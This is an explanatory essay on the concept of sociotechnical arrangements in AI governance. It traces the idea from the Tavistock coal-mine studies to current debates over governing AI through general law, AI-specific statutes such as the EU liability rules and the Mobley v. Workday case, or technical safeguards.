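# Sociotechnical arrangements in AI governance: what the term means and how law and policy scholars use it

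## What a sociotechnical arrangement is

A sociotechnical arrangement is a particular combination of technology, people, organisational routines and legal duties around a task. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers everything that determines what software does once an organisation starts using it, including who reads the output, how much time they have, what their employer rewards and what an affected person can legally demand. Many scholars of law and policy think regulators should govern this whole combination. Others would rely mainly on legal rules, or on technical safeguards in the software. The idea began in British coal mines, decades before it was applied to AI.

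### The coal mines

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body, had public money to study working practices that might raise industrial output without much new capital. Coal was then Britain's main source of power, and the industry had recently been nationalised. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that coal productivity had not risen in step with mechanisation, that miners were leaving for factory jobs, and that absence among those who stayed averaged 20%.

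Part of the explanation was how mechanisation had changed the crews. In unmechanised pits, small groups had been responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal and had mostly run themselves. The "longwall" method opened up a much longer coal face, where managers assigned each man a single task and relied on supervisors to coordinate the work. Ken Bamforth, a Tavistock fellow and former miner, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that men on a new seam had rebuilt the self-managing group at a higher level of mechanisation. They swapped jobs and shifts among themselves, accidents and absence were low, and output was high. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, then examined the conventional longwall system, which these men had avoided.

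In Trist's account, the state owned the coal industry, and an area manager and the miners had worked out the better arrangement before any researcher arrived. The regional coal board disliked the attention and stopped the research, because it feared that self-managing groups would weaken managers' control. Some later accounts, including ones in AI policy, say instead that a mine owner hired the researchers to rescue a failed installation.

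Trist, Higgin and colleagues later made proper measurements in the Durham coalfield. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, they compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits. Both faces had the same cutting technology and set of jobs, but the work was organised differently. The men on the "composite" face had formed one team, while those on the conventional face worked in fourteen separate groups.

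| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Separately paid groups | 14 | 1 |
| Face time spent on work outside the main cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Weeks worked before losing a production cycle | 12 | 65 |

The way the men were paid explains much of the gap. On the conventional face, each group was paid for its own task. The cuttermen were paid by the yards they cut, so they had little reason to mind leaving coal for someone else to dig out. The fillers, who shovelled the coal onto a conveyor, thought about tons and not about whether their roof supports would get in the way of the next shift. Nobody objected to being left extra work, because it brought extra pay. The researchers estimated that 25 of those 32 percentage points were work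 that one group had made for another. The composite team shared a single pay packet equally and rotated through the tasks, so a man who left extra work behind made trouble for his own team.

A comparison of one pair of coal faces is limited evidence for a theory. Trist and colleagues acknowledged that many conventional faces performed better than the one they studied and that some composite faces performed worse, and they claimed to have found the direction of the effect but not its size. The composite team had also picked its own members, which may explain some of the difference. A second comparison was more closely matched. Two composite teams worked adjacent panels with identical equipment, seam conditions and pay agreement, and differed mainly in how freely the men rotated. The team that rotated more extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal in every phase of the study.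 The gain was small, but the researchers considered it too regular to be due to chance.

The Tavistock group first described the lesson as finding the "best match" between the technical and social sides of work. Fred Emery, a colleague of Trist's, later recast it as joint optimisation. Machinery obeys the laws of nature, while people have purposes of their own, so understanding each side takes a different kind of knowledge. Yet neither side produces anything without the other. An engineer who picks the best machine and then fits a crew around it considers only some of the possible combinations and may well miss the best one. The same is true of a personnel department that improves morale without changing the jobs.

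The better arrangement was not permanent. In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, Allsop and Wray trace how miners' group autonomy survived new payment systems and several new technologies, until full automation let managers monitor the work as it happened.

### From the workplace to AI policy

The word also has roots in science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies produce knowledge and machines. Much of what follows comes from Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, an explainer for lawmakers that the research institute Data & Society published in 2024. Wiebe Bijker, a Dutch scholar trained in engineering, philosophy and sociology, asked why some early bicycle designs survived and others died out. Mechanics gave him only part of the answer. Bicycles let women travel much more freely, and some designers tried to restrain that freedom,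 while others built for daredevil young men. The Tavistock coal researchers had mostly taken the equipment as given and asked how people might organise around it, whereas Bijker asked how social expectations had shaped the equipment.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science policy, later applied the word to nations. Her "sociotechnical imaginaries" are visions of a good technological future that a country comes to share and then supports through policy. Chen and Metcalf apply the idea to AI, where the United States, the European Union and China each have a recognisable view of what the technology is for and which outcomes count as harmful.

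The two lineages still differ in spelling and, more substantially, in how they relate the social to the technical. Management writers tend to keep the hyphen in "socio-technical", while scholars of science and technology tend to drop it. Trist treated the social and the technical as distinct but coupled systems, which an analyst could describe separately before asking how they fitted together. Chen and Metcalf call technology and society inextricable. A regulator would find the older view easier to work with because she could say which part of a failing arrangement needs to change. But the older view also makes it easier to treat the technical part as finished and neutral before people become involved, a mistake the newer view guards against.

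The term became prominent in AI policy with the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Chen and Metcalf quote its statement that AI systems are "inherently socio-technical in nature". The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had already taken up the idea in October 2022, without defining the word. In January 2024 the British government's overview of its new AI Safety Institute called for "sociotechnical infrastructure" to understand and govern the risks of advanced AI, and research groups at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were using the word for some of their own work. Chen and Metcalf think the term may be among the most misunderstood in the field.

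### The parts of an arrangement

To illustrate the basic terms, suppose a company trains a program on past hiring records to score job applicants' CVs. The trained program is the AI model. The company adds a database, a tool for importing CVs and a screen that lists candidates in ranked order, and the whole package is the AI system. The company is the provider because it develops the system and supplies it under its own name.

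A hospital buys the package to shortlist nurses. The hospital is the deployer, and shortlisting nurses at that hospital is the use case. If the hospital later used the same scores to decide which staff to lay off, that would be a second use case. The code would be the same, but different people would be at risk and different laws would apply.

A sociotechnical arrangement includes people and rules as well as technology. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) draws on earlier philosophy of technology for three building blocks: technologies, human agents and institutions. Institutions here are rules, including informal habits as well as statutes, rather than organisations. For AI, van de Poel has proposed adding artificial agents and technical rules, because software that adapts to its surroundings behaves a little like a participant. Technical rules govern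 how artificial agents interact with each other and with other technology.

Kudina and van de Poel give the example of an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. They argue that whether the result is fair depends partly on the algorithm, but also on whether officials may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal to someone independent. Much the same questions apply to hiring. Suppose 300 people apply to the hospital, and the model ranks a well-qualified nurse 45th because she spent four years caring for a parent. The hospital could automatically reject everyone below 30th place, in which case nobody would read her application. Or it could have a recruiter read every file, allow the recruiter to move people up the list, and tell rejected applicants how to ask for a review.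 The nurse's score is the same either way, but she has a chance of being hired only under the second arrangement.

She has only a chance, though. If the second hospital gives its recruiter forty seconds a file and judges her by how quickly she fills posts, its practice may come to resemble the first hospital's, regardless of the written procedure. A description of an arrangement should therefore include workload and incentives as well as the formal rules.

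"Sociotechnical system" is the broader term, for technology and its human surroundings treated as one unit of analysis. "Arrangement" is more useful for a particular configuration that somebody could change. Kudina and van de Poel point out that people can rarely design a whole sociotechnical system from scratch, though they can often design an intervention in one. For example, the hospital can drop the cut-off at 30th place even though it can't redesign the labour market for nurses.

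### Description, method and standard

Writers on AI use "sociotechnical" to do three different jobs, and often slide from one to another without notice.

Sometimes "sociotechnical" is only descriptive. In *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, Donta, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply it to agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with some independence. They attribute the behaviour of these systems jointly to algorithms, data, organisational practices, regulation and social norms. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) defines a socio-technical AI system in terms of "coupled human–algorithm arrangements". These descriptions are accurate, but they fit the careless hospital as well as the careful one, and they would also fit a spreadsheet.

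"Sociotechnical" can also name a method, and Chen and Metcalf defend this sense of the word. They describe an empirical way of finding out how a technology behaves when people use it outside the laboratory. They don't offer it as a replacement for technical analysis, which has to establish whether the code works and meets its specification. A sociotechnical inquiry examines the systems around the technology and looks for the causes of success or failure in how the two interact. Chen and Metcalf insist that the word doesn't mean "ethical" or "good".

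The term is also sometimes used to set a standard that an arrangement has to meet. A companion sheet from Data & Society (2024) recommends that organisations stop using AI where it fails to show real-world effectiveness, and that the law require human recourse or appeal when algorithmic systems fail. It also recommends prohibiting AI altogether in some high-stakes areas, such as decisions about public benefits, however accurate the software is. There may be good reasons for these recommendations, but they don't follow from the method alone, so someone can accept the description and the method and still reject the standard. An investigator could establish exactly how a benefits office uses its software and would still need a view about what claimants are owed before concluding that the office should stop using it.

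### What "adequate" leaves open

The phrase "adequate sociotechnical arrangements" belongs to the third use. It seems to have no authoritative definition in law, technical standards or scholarship, and the idea usually appears under related names. A "sociotechnical system" is the unit of analysis, while "sociotechnical design" is the Tavistock practice of shaping work and equipment together. Winecoff, Tseng and colleagues compare "sociotechnical approaches" with a technical style of AI governance concerned with data, models and computing power. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) argues that policymakers should attend to how, when and why uses of AI produce "sociotechnical change", roughly a change in what people can do and how they relate to one another. These terms overlap, but studying sociotechnical change does not require a view about which arrangements are adequate.

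Whether an arrangement is "good enough" depends on its purpose, how it is tested and who judges it. The hospital's arrangement might fill posts quickly but fail to give applicants with career gaps a fair hearing. Even for a single purpose, the hospital could compare the rankings with nurses' later performance, compare shortlisting rates between groups of applicants, or check whether staff followed the written procedure. The arrangement might pass one of these tests and fail another. The Regulatory Review's *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase* (2022) applies the word "adequate" to an organisation's management programme. On that view, choosing a responsible vendor or adding testing requirements to the contract would not settle whether the hospital's arrangement is good enough, because separate requirements split up the risks and give an illusion of control.

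In the coal mines, the assessment of a work arrangement depended on who made it. The managers of the conventional face considered it a normal operation and a regular producer. They had grown used to its performance, and when the researchers first showed them the figures, they did not believe that the team's organisation could be to blame. The researchers found that the face was producing over a fifth less than it could. When the Tavistock team reported to the National Coal Board in 1958, the Board did not dispute the results. It left things as they were because it was closing uneconomic pits and did not want to upset its dealings with the union. Better evidence would not have settled that disagreement, because the Board had a different purpose. Statutes that call for "appropriate" or "sufficient" measures raise the same difficulty.

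### How researchers use the word now

Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025), in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, set out to map the confusion. In October 2024 they searched three academic databases, with no limit on date, and retrieved 1,525 articles. They were still screening these when they presented the paper at a workshop in Yokohama in April 2025, and the findings are preliminary. The findings cover only how authors conceive of sociotechnical AI. The team plans to study two other dimensions later, what authors include in their analysis and how they use the concept in research.

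Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish three modes of engagement. In the instrumental mode, authors borrow the vocabulary to make a technical product look legitimate, marketable or compliant. For example, a developer might add a checklist of social considerations at the end of a project, or a company might publish principles with no mechanism for putting them into practice. Mehrotra and colleagues think the EU's AI Act has inadvertently encouraged this. In the implementation-oriented mode, people try to change how AI is built and deployed, for instance by involving affected people in design or by auditing a system in its setting. They struggle to turn abstract theory into procedures and to reconcile standard procedures with attention to local context. In the critical mode, scholars ask whose knowledge counts and whose interests a technical configuration serves, and they also examine labour exploitation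 and the environment. The weakness of this mode, in the team's view, is that critical scholars can end up talking only to each other and never produce an alternative that anyone could adopt.

These modes concern how seriously an author takes the idea, so each can occur with the description, the method or the standard. A vendor can accurately describe a hiring tool as sociotechnical in a brochure and still be using the word as decoration. The paper does not count how many articles fall into each mode, so it can't show that decoration is the most common. Its conclusion that the terminology is now "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow" is an experienced group's impression from reading still in progress. That impression fits what Chen and Metcalf noticed in policy documents a year earlier, but the two observations are not fully independent, since Mehrotra and colleagues cite the earlier brief.

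The word has also come to describe larger systems. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies it to AI as a whole. The research tradition Herrera draws on defines a regime as a fairly stable configuration of technologies, markets, institutions, rules and habits. Herrera's regime has four linked parts. Finance pays for infrastructure, and infrastructure shapes what AI can do. Capability makes productivity gains possible without guaranteeing them, and expectations of those gains feed back into finance. Herrera warns of "structural misalignment", in which the parts move at different speeds, as when investment runs ahead of realised productivity or technical capability outgrows what organisations can absorb. In this account, governing AI means keeping these relations in balance, and checking individual systems for safety and fairness is a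 necessary but small part of that. Herrera describes the propositions as conceptual and not empirically validated, and uses Spain and Chile as illustrations.

Trist's 1981 account already included a "macrosocial" level above the work group and the organisation, which covered whole industrial sectors. Emery had proposed narrower limits in 1959, keeping the term for organisations that depend directly on material equipment for their output and excluding those that deal mainly in values or power. Larger arrangements are harder to study and change. In Durham, researchers could find two coal faces with the same machinery and see what effect a different way of working had. A hospital could try two shortlisting rules in successive months. Researchers can make few such clean comparisons for a regime that includes capital markets, chip supply and national policy, and no single body can rearrange it.

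## The view that legal rules should do the work

When a sociotechnical arrangement fails, courts decide who must pay by asking whether somebody owed a duty, broke it and caused a loss. They seldom study the whole arrangement. People who want to govern AI mainly through legal rules see this narrow focus as a strength. A hospital can divide the shortlisting of job applicants between software and recruiters however it likes, as long as it answers for the result, and no official has to become an expert in its staffing. Supporters disagree about which rules to rely on. Some trust general law that predates AI, while others want statutes written for AI or rights that individuals can enforce in court.

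### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, a US federal appeals judge, gave the case for general law its nickname at a 1996 conference on the law of cyberspace. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, he recalled a dean of the University of Chicago's law school who was proud that it offered no course on "the law of the horse". Many court cases deal with horse sales, racing, veterinary care and injuries caused by horses. But a student who took a single course on all of them would learn a little about each and miss the principles of contract, property and tort (the law of civil wrongs) that govern them. Easterbrook expected a law of cyberspace to be shallow in the same way. He advised lawyers to develop a sound law of intellectual property and then apply it to computer networks.

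Much of this was advice to law teachers, but Easterbrook also thought that lawmakers often get things wrong, especially when a technology is changing fast. He still wanted the law to provide clear rules, property rights where none existed and institutions that would help people bargain. The users of cyberspace could then work out the rest.

Lawyers call a rule technology-neutral when it depends on what someone did or caused, whatever tool they used. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (January 2026) defends such rules for the age of AI. It describes a recurring pattern in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation that ages badly. In 1901, for example, Minnesota began requiring licences for elevator operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

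Dickinson would rather rely mostly on the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. Its rules are general, so they bind politically favoured firms as well as unpopular ones. They are stable enough for people to plan around, and judges can adapt them to facts that no legislature foresaw. He doubts that lawmakers can match this. To write good rules for self-driving cars, they would need to understand the sensors and know how much risk people in each town will accept, and nobody can collect the second kind of knowledge in one place. Legislators therefore turn to industry for expertise, and large firms recommend rules that they already meet and that smaller rivals can't afford to. Once passed, the rules are hard to repeal.

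His best example is defamation. ChatGPT once gave users false information that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Existing law could apply even though no human wrote the libel, because it requires the defendant to have published the words with some degree of fault, not to have written them. In 1983 a Georgia court considered a telephone directory that had misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, an AI developer could be liable if careless design produced the falsehood, or if it learned of the falsehood and kept publishing it.

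Physical accidents are harder. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and nobody can trace the error to a particular design choice. Dickinson lists several ways in which courts could respond:

- They could leave the loss with the injured person and her insurer.
- They could impose strict liability, so that the manufacturer pays even without proof of fault.
- They could apply *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that presumes carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it.
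- They could compare the AI's record with the average harm that humans and other AI systems cause at the same task, as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed.

In a similar case in 2013, a US federal judge let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars go forward even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the software bug responsible.

This is good evidence that judges can adapt, but weaker evidence for stability. Dickinson does not choose among these options, which range from no compensation to automatic compensation. A manufacturer that doesn't know which one a court will adopt has little to plan around. His defence of the common law also relies quite heavily on legislation. When he argues that existing law can deal with manipulative website design, he cites the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 and state consumer protection statutes as well as the common law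 of fraud. So his examples support technology-neutral law better than they support relying on judges.

### Rules and rights written for AI

The second group thinks general principles are no longer enough. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, argue that Easterbrook's position does not hold for AI. He wrote when digital systems were fairly simple and their social effects limited. AI systems can be opaque even to experts, can change after release, and are now used in medicine, finance and criminal justice. Regulators lack the expertise to audit them and tend to act only after serious harm, a lag known as the pacing problem. Currie and colleagues want providers of high-risk systems to carry out documented risk management before entering the market.

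Not all of Currie and colleagues' examples support their argument. They cite the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which Italy temporarily banned the service over privacy concerns. But Italy acted within months, using the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a technology-neutral law from 2016. The legislation that lagged was the EU's AI Act, whose negotiators had to hurry to deal with a kind of model that the first drafters had not anticipated. Currie and colleagues also observe that a customer service chatbot becomes much riskier when someone uses it for mental health advice, but this is a problem for fixed statutory categories at least as much as for general principles.

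Their argument is stronger for what they call structural risks, such as AI-powered disinformation or a few firms' control of AI infrastructure. A court needs a claimant with a definite loss. No individual voter can show what she lost because of widespread fabricated news, so courts may never get a case from which to develop a common-law rule. Easterbrook's approach fails here for reasons unrelated to how fast the technology changes.

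People who want new legislation then have to decide what it should protect. *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) describes a long-running dispute between risk-based and rights-based regulation. A risk-based law sorts uses of AI by how much harm they might do and puts the heaviest duties on the most dangerous. The AI Act does this, and software that screens CVs falls into its high-risk tier. A rights-based law gives every person a minimum level of protection, and an organisation that doesn't provide it breaks the law. The GDPR is the usual example.

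Suppose the hospital's old paper process wrongly rejected 5% of qualified nurses and its new software wrongly rejects 2%. A risk-based regulator could reasonably call that an improvement and turn to more serious risks. A rights-based lawyer would say that each nurse in the 2% is still owed a reason and a review, even though the error rate has fallen. In practice the statutes mix the two approaches. The AI Act bans some uses, and the GDPR requires a formal impact assessment only where the risk is likely to be high. The two sides still disagree about whether reducing average harm can excuse a wrong to one person.

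Critics of risk-based law object that many of the harms it addresses are hard to measure and that people disagree about what counts as a harm. Julie Cohen and Ari Waldman warn of "regulatory managerialism", in which regulators adopt the methods and aims of private management and end up checking efficiency and process. Margot Kaminski points out that a risk score leaves out a person's interest in being treated with dignity and given a justification. But rights can conflict. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether hiring software disadvantages Black applicants needs data on race, which privacy law discourages employers from collecting.

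Mulligan and Bamberger think the choice between risks and rights is misdirected. They want agencies that already know a field, such as health or housing, to decide with the public which values matter there, and then assess risks to those values. Mulligan held a senior technology post in the Biden White House, and the article's favourable examples come from that administration, so it partly defends work she took part in. Still, the argument shows a gap in both approaches. A legislature can grant a right to fair treatment in one sentence, but somebody has to work out what fair treatment requires in a particular hospital, and anyone treated unfairly has to be able to prove it.

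### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California shows how broadly old statutes can apply and how hard it can be to prove a violation. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through recruitment software made by the US company Workday and received no offers. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection by 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, relying on decades-old federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability. His main claim is disparate impact, which means that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, even if no one intended to discriminate.

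Those laws bind employers and employment agencies. Workday replied that it was neither, only a software vendor, and that extending the law to vendors was up to Congress. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), because the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If a company delegates a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting candidates, whoever performs it can be liable as the company's agent, whether a person or a program does the rejecting.

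Lin used a spreadsheet to illustrate the theory's limit. If an employer uses one to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product took no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. At the hearing, Lin had also asked about a vendor whose tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without employers' knowledge. Those employers would have no discriminatory intent, so it seems that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

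Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it screens candidates rather than finding them. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because awareness of a discriminatory effect does not amount to intent. At that stage she had to assume that his factual allegations were true, so she decided that the law could apply to Workday but left open whether its software had discriminated.

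That question was still open in late 2026. In May 2025 the court provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In March 2026 it rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims over age. Bussing considered this ruling unremarkable in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June the court also allowed claims under California law. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report that on those claims Workday would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable for theirs.

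On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse class actions that could cover millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. Each customer decides whether to switch those features on. Of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had switched them on and nearly 500 had not, and applicants reported the same rejection or silence from both groups. If that is right, it weakens the inference from Mobley's many rejections. But rejection and silence are so common in job applications that the comparison can't rule out a problem with the software either. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

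The case partly supports the argument for general law. Lin needed no AI statute, and she reached her answer by asking what function the employer had delegated, much as Easterbrook would have wished. But she was interpreting legislation. The existing law could apply to new software because Congress had already outlawed a specific wrong, discrimination by private employers, and had done so in general terms, including the word "agent" in the definition.

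### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) changes who must prove what in liability claims. It entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It is due to apply from that date and covers products that reach the market afterwards. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which was written with physical goods in mind and left it unclear whether software was covered.

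Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it comes inside a device or through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they need not show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release.

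Take a patient whose insulin app recommends a dangerous dose the day after an update. She has her medical records and the app's history, but the test results and source code are with the manufacturer. If she can present enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the app was defective in any of three situations:

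- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The app breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

Even after disclosure, the patient's experts may be unable to explain what the model did, so a further presumption applies to complex products. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can't avoid liability on the ground that the defect arose after the sale if an update under its control introduced the defect. But it may have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which could matter a good deal for AI models whose behaviour surprises their developers.

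The directive does not fit neatly into either camp. A legislature passed it partly in response to AI, but it applies to lawnmowers as well as language models. Dickinson thinks legal change should be "rare, modest, and general", and a product liability law revised after nearly forty years comes close to that. General liability and AI-specific legislation can also support each other, because under the directive a breach of a statutory safety requirement can help an injured person establish a defect.

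### Late, hidden and shared

One objection to liability is that it comes after the harm. Mobley's first applications date from 2017, and a decade later the parties will still be arguing about who may sue together. Defenders reply that firms take care in advance because they expect to pay later, and that easier proof makes payment more likely. That seems right for a medical device maker with assets and insurance, but less convincing for a company that would be bankrupt before judgment, or for small losses spread over so many people that nobody sues. Disclosure duties and presumptions improve the odds of winning a case, but they don't make it happen sooner.

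They help much more with missing evidence, and *Mobley* shows why claimants need them. In May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the confidentiality of legal advice protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits, according to a summary by PYMNTS, a business news site. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a blog on defending class actions, advise other companies to run their bias testing under lawyers' direction. That advice is sound for their clients, but if firms follow it, applicants will have the most trouble getting the most useful evidence of discrimination.

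The plaintiffs also wanted the job applications themselves. The court held that Workday did not control these, because its contracts leave ownership of the data with its customers, as CDF Labor Law (2026) notes. Yet some of the outside companies the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs eventually obtained did not include it. A rule like the EU's, which creates a presumption against a defendant that withholds relevant evidence, would put pressure on a vendor in this position, but it might not help with records the vendor really doesn't hold.

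The EU's new rule would not help a rejected job applicant. The directive compensates death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, and its preamble states that discrimination alone does not trigger liability. European discrimination law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2012, in a case brought by the rejected software developer Galina Meister, that applicants have no right to learn whom the employer hired or why, although a court may weigh a refusal to disclose this against the employer. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have added disclosure duties for such claims, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. Disclosure and presumptions are a good answer to the evidence problem, but legislators have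 so far provided both for insulin apps and not for hiring.

Responsibility spread over many actors is the hardest of the three difficulties to resolve. Lin's theory of agency extends liability to the employer's vendor, and under the directive an injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of several liable companies, which then divide it among themselves. These tools work when each company has committed a legally recognised wrong. Matthijs Maas criticises law-centred approaches for dividing AI's effects among existing legal fields, and the hospital example shows how a problem can be left outside all of them. The hospital's recruiter has forty seconds for each file, so she accepts the software's ranking. The vendor can say that it supplied a recommendation for a person to review, and the hospital can say that a person reviewed it. Product liability law does not address a recruiter's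 workload, and discrimination law is relevant only if the nurses who lose out belong disproportionately to a protected group.

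## The view that technical safeguards should do the work

Regulation by design means building a rule into a technology so that breaking it becomes hard or impossible. The recruiter who has forty seconds for each file is a hard case for a court, but a programmer could deal with it quite easily in this way. The vendor could change its software so that nobody can reject an applicant until her file has been open for three minutes. Every hospital that uses the package would get the new rule with the next update, and no nurse would have to hire a lawyer or obtain the vendor's test data.

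Courts hear only the cases that people bring, usually years after the harm, and inspectors can visit only a few hospitals. Software can apply a rule to every file before anyone loses a job. Acting early matters most when the harm is irreversible, such as a death, because compensation cannot adequately make up for it.

### Code as a regulator

The American law professor Lawrence Lessig gave the best-known account of how software controls people. In a short essay of January 2000, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he argued that the internet's hardware and software already regulate behaviour. Its basic protocols move data without checking what it contains or who sent it, so governments find it hard to censor political speech online and equally hard to stop child pornography.

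Programmers can change these features. Lessig's main example is proof of identity. A driver who shows the police a licence reveals her name, age and address, because a plastic card can't show one fact and hide the rest. A website that admits only adults could use a certificate that confirms only a visitor's age, or one that reveals everything on it. Both designs enforce the age limit, but only the first protects privacy. Lessig expected programmers not to build the first unless customers or the law gave them a reason to.

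Lessig describes code as a threat to liberty. People write it, so the public can either take part in the programmers' choices or let the programmers choose everyone's values. Mulligan and Bamberger later took up the same problem as "governance-by-design". Lessig also thought that ordinary law was sometimes the better tool. When a music program called RealJukebox was found to be secretly reporting on its users' hard disks, he suggested treating the data as the users' property, so that taking it without permission would be theft. His essay supports the claim that code is powerful, but not the view that governance should rely mostly on code.

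### Technological management

The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword distinguishes tools that support a rule from tools that make the rule unnecessary. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019), he places them on a spectrum from soft to hard. A surveillance camera is soft because it makes offenders more likely to be caught but leaves them free to offend. He calls the hard end "technological management", which limits what people can do in practice, whatever the rules say. One of his examples is a golf cart with satellite positioning that cannot leave the path, so the club no longer needs to fine anyone for driving on the grass.

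After an unauthorised drone closed Gatwick airport, near London, for two days in December 2018, some people wanted tougher rules. The government widened the no-fly zone around airports to three miles, though this does little to stop an operator who was already ignoring the narrower zone. Others wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone near a runway, or would at least bring it down.

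Brownsword uses this contrast to explain Easterbrook's position on the law of the horse. Easterbrook has what Brownsword calls a coherentist mindset. People with this mindset ask how a new technology fits existing legal categories. Legislators tend to ask which rule would achieve their purpose. People with a "technocratic" mindset look for a technical solution before drafting any rule.

Technical solutions can fail politically even when they are expected to save lives. In the 1970s, US officials considered a device that would immobilise a car unless its occupants wore their seat belts. The Department of Transportation estimated that it would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year. Congress rejected it in 1974, largely because its members regarded the car as a private space. A driver can break a seat-belt law and risk a fine, but the device would have left her no choice. Removing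 that choice makes hard safeguards effective, but it also gives people a reason to oppose them.

### Technical AI governance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". It distinguishes this field from safety research aimed at improving AI systems directly. The tools can show where governance is needed, help officials choose between policies, and provide ways to enforce or comply with them. For example, tracking progress in video generation helps officials anticipate convincing fakes, and a reliable way to test a model without seeing its inner workings would help outside auditors enforce safety requirements.

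The tools apply to four targets. Data is the material used to train and test a model, and compute is the chips and other hardware. "Models and algorithms" includes the trained model and the software that produces and runs it. Deployment covers real-world use and its effects. For each target, Reuel and colleagues ask what governing bodies need to be able to do. They list six capacities, the last two of which apply across all four targets.

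| Capacity | What it involves | Example of an open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating capabilities, risks and social effects | Measuring a system's effects after release |
| Access | Letting outsiders study systems and data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Giving third parties access to models |
| Verification | Checking claims about how a system was built and behaves | Confirming where a chip is |
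| Security | Preventing unauthorised access, use or tampering | Stopping the theft of a model |
| Operationalisation | Turning laws and principles into procedures or standards | Translating policy goals into technical requirements |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI and its effects are changing | Mapping supply chains |

Some of these tools would help courts too. In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs could not get the bias tests that Workday's lawyers had commissioned. If an outside auditor could test a vendor's model reliably, applicants would depend less on evidence the defendant controls.

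Technical knowledge can also prevent poorly targeted laws. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, using technical specifications to define which chips were covered. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold a model called the A800 that complied with the controls but could still do complex AI work. It was a top seller in China until officials revised the controls a year later. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department was still closing gaps, as Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

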